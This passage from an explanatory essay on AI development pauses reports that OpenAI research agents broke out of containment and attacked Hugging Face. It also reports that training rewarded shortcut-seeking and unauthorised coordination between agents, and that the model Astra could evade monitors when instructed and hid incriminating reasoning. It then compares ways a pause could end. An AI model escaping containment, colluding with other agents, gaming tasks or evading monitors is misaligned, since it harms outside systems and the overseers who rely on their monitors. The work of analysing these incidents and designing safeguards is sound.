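OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before July, it had monitored many training runs but not the tests in which the attack began. By mid-August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI estimated that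 the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It calculated that the same system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though it had improved the monitor with the benefit of hindsight.

As for the research model that had led the attack, OpenAI did not repair it. It locked the weights away.

### Changes to the models' dispositions

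OpenAI looked for causes in training and found that some of the behaviour had been rewarded there. Agents that searched their surroundings for shortcuts sometimes received full marks, and this became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised contact between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks agents carried this habit over from tasks where it had trained them to work together.

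A more local contributing cause was that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something they shouldn't. A developer can remove or repair an impossible task, but the agents would still be persistent, which is useful in ordinary work.

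OpenAI therefore began to use graders that score how an agent completes a task as well as whether it succeeds. These graders reward agents for recognising that a task is broken and for stopping safely or asking for help. The company is building training tasks that teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that lack proper authority. It applied alignment reward models, which score behaviour for safety and honesty, to more of its reinforcement learning, and added more examples of safe behaviour to pretraining. OpenAI had been developing many of these methods before the attack. The pretraining changes can help only models it has not yet trained.

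There is some evidence of progress. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of attempts when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends partly on the number of attempts, since by the rule of three even 300 clean attempts would be compatible with a rate of 1%. OpenAI also modelled the test on an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of temptation.

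OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers instructed it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did this without being instructed to. If the flags depended partly on what Astra wrote in its reasoning, some of the improvement may have come from Astra writing less down.

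Another experiment shows how hard it is to separate a model's dispositions from the effects of its surroundings. OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. The weights were the same in both cases, so the added instructions and software seem to have made attacks less likely without removing the model's underlying disposition to attack.

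### Whether the pauses fixed the right thing

On one reading, each of OpenAI's repairs fixed a real defect, but none removed the models' tendency to look for more gaps. OpenAI closed some gaps on 5 and 6 July, and agents got out through another. It spent late July and August on a far larger overhaul, and a research model found a new gap 23 days after the big run restarted.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI treats its problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to find out what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training produced them, ideally with independent researchers doing or checking the work. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which makes it less plausible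 that the cause was a few mistakes in one company's network.

A weakness of this reading is that nobody knows how to remove such a disposition on a schedule. A company that refused to resume until it had removed the disposition might wait for years, and it would need to run capable models during that time to study them. Containment makes that study possible. OpenAI would also want containment even if it believed it had fixed the disposition, in case it was wrong.

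On this other view, the September pause shows the new arrangements working. In July, agents had internet access for 11 days before an alarm led anyone to the cause. In September, the alarm came within 15 minutes and the run was over in two and a half hours. OpenAI then paid for a broad attack on its own defences that went beyond the gap the agent had used. Kahn notes that, until September, the company had reported no unauthorised activity after 20 July, although its largest run was on hold for more than five weeks of that period.

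The improvement is probably real, but only OpenAI can see most of the evidence for it. Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not confirmed this. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

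Containment is therefore the stronger reason for resuming work but the weaker reason for believing that the models are safe. OpenAI could meet the exit condition for the September pause without learning why the agent had tried to get out. The same was broadly true in July. Only the hold on the largest run had a condition that mentioned alignment, and OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

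The sequence looks a little like the Comet's in 1954, when flights resumed after many sensible repairs and another aircraft broke up. But OpenAI knew which gap its agents had used each time, and the later failure was much milder. A closer comparison is the steel enclosure around the 787's battery, which also contained the effects of a fault that nobody had explained. Unlike a battery, though, an AI agent can search its containment for weaknesses, and its successor may be better at finding them.

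OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the company's closest equivalent to Boeing's tests, an attack by its own agents. Such an attack can show at most that models of about that ability did not find another way out in the time they had, so a more capable model would need a new test. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

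## What could end an AI pause when there is nothing to repair

OpenAI could end its September pause once it had closed a gap in its network. A pause over a model's capability or disposition needs a different condition for ending. The main options are a date, a demonstration of safety, an agreed limit on risk, containment that matches the model's abilities, and a specified gain in knowledge.

### The clinical hold

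American drug regulation already lets officials stop work because they know too little. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA an application describing its animal studies, manufacturing methods and plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a clinical hold.

Section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the grounds for such a hold. One is that the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. Another is that the application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risk. In the second case, the FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drug, and the company has to supply the missing information.

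The FDA must explain a hold in writing within 30 days of imposing it. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to respond, and the trial can't go ahead until the FDA agrees. Neither deadline limits the hold itself, which can last indefinitely. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from continuing until it supplied enough information to assess the next model. The legal idea carries over easily, but an AI regulator would know much less than the FDA about what to ask for. Decades of drug trials have shown which animal tests and blood measurements tend to predict harm, and a first trial can start with small doses in a few volunteers. Nobody has a comparable list of tests for a frontier model. Competition also matters less with drugs, since a hold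 on one company's drug doesn't make a rival's drug more dangerous.

### A fixed waiting period

A date is the simplest exit condition, because everyone can tell when it has arrived. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, which would ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It did not explain what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

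Amodei complained that there was nothing useful to do with the time in 2023. That is a fair criticism of the letter as a plan for alignment research, but it is less fair to the protocols, because experts could have worked out how to audit a developer without a more capable model to practise on.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted more time for two reasons. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

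The legal wait that Amodei proposed in November is much narrower than the pause in the 2023 letter. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. It could still use the new model for other things and the old one for research. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei describing the wait as "a control rod" on the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

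A pause with a set end date also ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Amodei would deal with this by letting a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially, but the agency would need grounds for doing so, and a date doesn't provide any. Somebody would also have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and a developer that improved its model in many small steps might avoid the wait altogether. When Lifland estimated how much delay the proposal would cause, he generously assumed it covered every small improvement.

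In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Häggström (2026) attacked the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits would delay that point by 84 days, or by less if anyone made progress during them.

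A much longer lag would address part of this criticism. Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests barring AI research from using any model less than six months old, or any model made after January 2026. Westover also suggests capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. The main attraction of these rules is that officials could apply them without judging how dangerous any particular model was. The rules are meant as stopgaps, so they still need their own exit condition.

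Anthropic set both a date and a standard for starting its delayed pretraining run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic moved the run from November to January, mainly to improve both. The announcement included no test of whether the company had reached the higher standard.

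One reader asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public false claim would probably provoke a whistleblower. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to check whether the pause is real, which would be a better safeguard than relying on a whistleblower.

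### A demonstration of safety

A developer could stay paused until it had made a convincing argument that going ahead was safe, rather than until a set date. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have used safety cases for decades.

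On 28 September 2026, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI published guidelines for applying the idea to the training of frontier models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details of how a run would get approval:

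1. The training team explains how it has dealt with three things: the training itself, the containment around the model, and the monitoring. For example, it has to look for tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model notices when it is being tested.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
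3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately begins a plan to pause all related training.

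The fourth step improves on most of the holds in this history because permission to continue lapses when the argument for it fails. The written dissent is also a good idea, and nobody had to write one for the Comet in March 1954. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which has not published a level of risk at which they should use it.

OpenAI is open about how far this falls short. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". For now, the condition for a run is that the documentation exists and the reviewers accept it.

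Some of the difficulty comes before anyone gathers evidence. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system they want to argue is safe. They then state its operating conditions, and usually consider only its intended use. For a robotaxi, the conditions might be certain streets in certain weather. It's hard to know where the boundary should have gone for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they contacted one another and used services that nobody had meant them to have. Long argues that such problems are scientific, and that established engineering methods don't solve them.

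Westover goes further, saying that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He therefore expects that companies under pressure to continue would get their cases approved on weak grounds and carry on "with a stamp of approval". He also lists the opposite danger, that a demand for proof might delay development too long. The outcome would depend largely on who judged the cases and what they stood to lose.

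Westover also objects that checking models before deployment could stop a developer too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Thieves might also steal a dangerous model, or the method for making it, before the developer deployed anything. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this objection because they cover training as well as deployment, but they still let a developer keep going until its argument fails.

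### An agreed limit on risk

A law could let development resume once the risk fell below a set figure. Amodei's proposed legislation is similar but sets no figure, and would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, because AI risk assessment is still so crude.

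Even choosing a limit is hard, because risk accumulates with each new model. If the limit were a 1% chance of catastrophe per model, and the risks were independent, ten models at the limit would carry a total risk of about 10%, and 30 models about 26%. The limit would therefore have to cover a period or a whole industry. Someone would then have to show that the industry was below it, and informed estimates of the danger from AI differ far too much for that. The discussion might resemble the dispute over altered flu viruses, where two estimates were millions of times apart.

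Developers have therefore looked for something they can measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss).

An average loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2. Publishing such figures gives competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's progress, but Pachocki thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

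Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply.

Loss is available early, so a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining and could stop before making one that is too capable. But loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their skill at breaking into computers. Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks that a complete system of limits would have to make up for.

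A capability limit also defines when a developer should stop, but not when it can start again. Pachocki's milestone is meant to define the restart point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a related limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as requiring developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. In both proposals, a pause would begin at a numerical limit and end on a harder judgement about understanding or safeguards.

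### Containment matched to capability

The biologists of 1975 resumed work by matching their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar approach for American AI policy. Government laboratories, defence and health agencies and others would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal bases these levels on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for work on dangerous microbes. Independent examiners would check that developers complied.

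Companies have long had rules of this type. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment if a developer's safeguards were not good enough to manage the risks. Under the proposed framework, companies would no longer decide what counts as good enough.

Engineers can finish building containment, so this condition is more likely than most to end a pause within months. If nobody can build safeguards for the highest level, only work at that level stays paused, as happened with the few experiments that the scientists at Asilomar advised against.

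The difficulty is deciding which safeguards each level requires. Biologists could measure how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but a developer can't test its barriers against a model it hasn't made yet. Containment is also little help against harm from ordinary use, such as a shift in the balance between attackers and defenders once the public has the model.

### A stated gain in knowledge

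Someone who thinks the problem is ignorance might want the pause to last until people have learned some particular thing. Amodei's argument for using the extra time on alignment and Pachocki's milestones both fit this approach, but a milestone has to be specific enough for people to tell whether a developer has reached it.

Audits like those in AuditBench could provide a condition for ending a pause. Suppose developers agreed to stay paused until an auditor could find at least 95% of the bad dispositions that an independent team had planted in models. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the auditor would have to succeed with 59 models in a row to rule out a lower success rate at the usual 5% significance level. The best method in AuditBench would have almost no chance of passing this test.

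Good auditors would also often fail the test. An auditor with a true success rate of 99% would have only about a 55% chance of getting through 59 models without a miss. A developer whose auditor failed would have a reasonable case for trying again, but retries weaken the test badly. An auditor with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass about one time in 20, so it would have roughly even odds of passing at least once in 14 separate attempts. The agreement would need to limit the number of attempts before the first one began.

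Even a clear pass would mainly be evidence about planted dispositions, so this milestone is probably too weak to justify unlimited development. It might justify one more step, followed by a new audit.

The AI Futures Project has a far more demanding milestone in mind. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a specified level of capability. Lifland wants to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten human existence until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Westover would use a pause partly to develop a proper science of risk assessment. Both goals are sensible, but they leave open what result would be sufficient, and people who disagree about AI now would probably disagree about that too.

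### Whether learning requires a more capable model

A condition based on knowledge can be met only if people can learn during the pause. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, disputed that they could in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that alignment researchers, like other engineers, make progress by trying ideas on real systems and seeing what goes wrong. Before capable language models existed, they had to rely largely on theory, and in Belrose's view they achieved little. Belrose argued that a pause would cut off the supply of new models to learn from. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023 for doing safety research on the most capable models available.

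The obvious reply is that researchers can still study existing models during a pause in training. This reply was weak in 2023 but is stronger now if Amodei is right about how much current models can teach, and much recent work suggests that he is. Researchers ran many of the experiments on emergent misalignment on GPT-4o or small open-weight models, long after more capable ones were available, and they were still finding new problems in 2026.

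Belrose's argument still has some force for dispositions that appear only in more capable models. How much it matters depends on how well lessons from one generation of models apply to the next. Researchers could measure this by taking a method developed entirely on an older model, applying it unchanged to a newer one and seeing how much worse it did. If most methods still worked after several generations, a long pause on current models would be worthwhile. If they failed with each new generation, researchers would soon be refining techniques for systems that nobody was worried about.

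In that case, though, it might be sensible to take one contained step at a time. A developer could train a somewhat more capable model, keep it isolated, study it until there was nothing more to learn from it, and then decide whether to train the next. Belrose's argument is a strong objection to a single long halt but a much weaker one to a series of short halts.

Belrose also warned that computer chips and research ideas would accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended, and that development might move to less careful countries. The usual reply is that an international pause should restrict chips and research as well. In principle this deals with both problems, but it makes the pause much larger and more intrusive.

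### Pauses with no end date

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superintelligence likely to be catastrophic, accept that drawback. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), they propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above a set amount of computation, track AI chips to enforce the limit, and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would have no set end date and would continue until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Scher and his colleagues recognise that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

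The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate an agreement, either the one above or the Project's own Plan A. If negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, and would try to slow China down. So even this pause could end without anyone having learned how to build AI safely.

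Häggström compares Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. When he read the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. He wants the driver to stop, and he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. In his view, it could choose never to build the technology.

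A reader of StanislavKrym's post gave the standard objection to stopping alone. If things would go well 80% of the time with Anthropic in the lead but only 60% with somebody else there, then Anthropic makes matters worse by dropping out. The figures were only illustrative, and the conclusion also depends on whether stopping would persuade anyone else to stop. Suppose it might lead to a general pause that raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%. With the reader's figures, stopping would be the better choice if it had more than a 57% chance of leading to that pause. Few people would put the chance so high, but the threshold drops to about 14% for someone who thinks things would go well 65% of the time with Anthropic in the lead, instead of 80%.

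Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. On this view, development continues until somebody shows that AI can't be made safe, which reverses Häggström's burden of proof.

| Proposal | What people would learn | What would be enough | If the answer never comes |
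|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | How to write and audit shared safety rules | Systems that are safe beyond reasonable doubt | Unstated; six months was a minimum |
| Amodei's legal wait | Whatever tests show in 60 to 90 days | The date | The model joins AI research, unless an agency extends the wait |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Whether training, containment and monitoring look adequate | A written case that no senior reviewer vetoes | The run stays stopped, if reviewers hold firm |
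| Pachocki's common limits | How to understand and monitor more capable models | An agreed milestone | Developers stay below the limit |
| AI Futures Project | How to build advanced AI safely | High confidence | The slowdown continues, or development resumes slowly if China races |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | How to develop AI without catastrophic risk | Development that no longer carries that risk | The halt continues |
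| Häggström's stop | Whether anyone should build superintelligence at all | Unstated | Nobody builds it |

The last column shows why people fear an indefinite pause. If work resumes by default, a developer that wants to continue can simply wait, and has little reason to help anyone look for evidence of danger. But people who never wanted the technology can prolong a pause that continues by default by asking for more evidence. Gain-of-function researchers have some experience of this, having gone through successive suspensions while the size of the risk remained in dispute.

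A law could reduce both problems by making the pause expire unless legislators renewed it after a public report on what researchers had learned. A long pause would then need repeated renewals, and its supporters would have to keep showing that the time was useful. But a legislature might let the pause lapse because of an election or a rival's new model, even if the danger had not shrunk. That risk gives people who think the technology could kill everyone good reason to refuse automatic expiry, while those who expect it to cure most diseases have good reason to refuse a halt with no end date.
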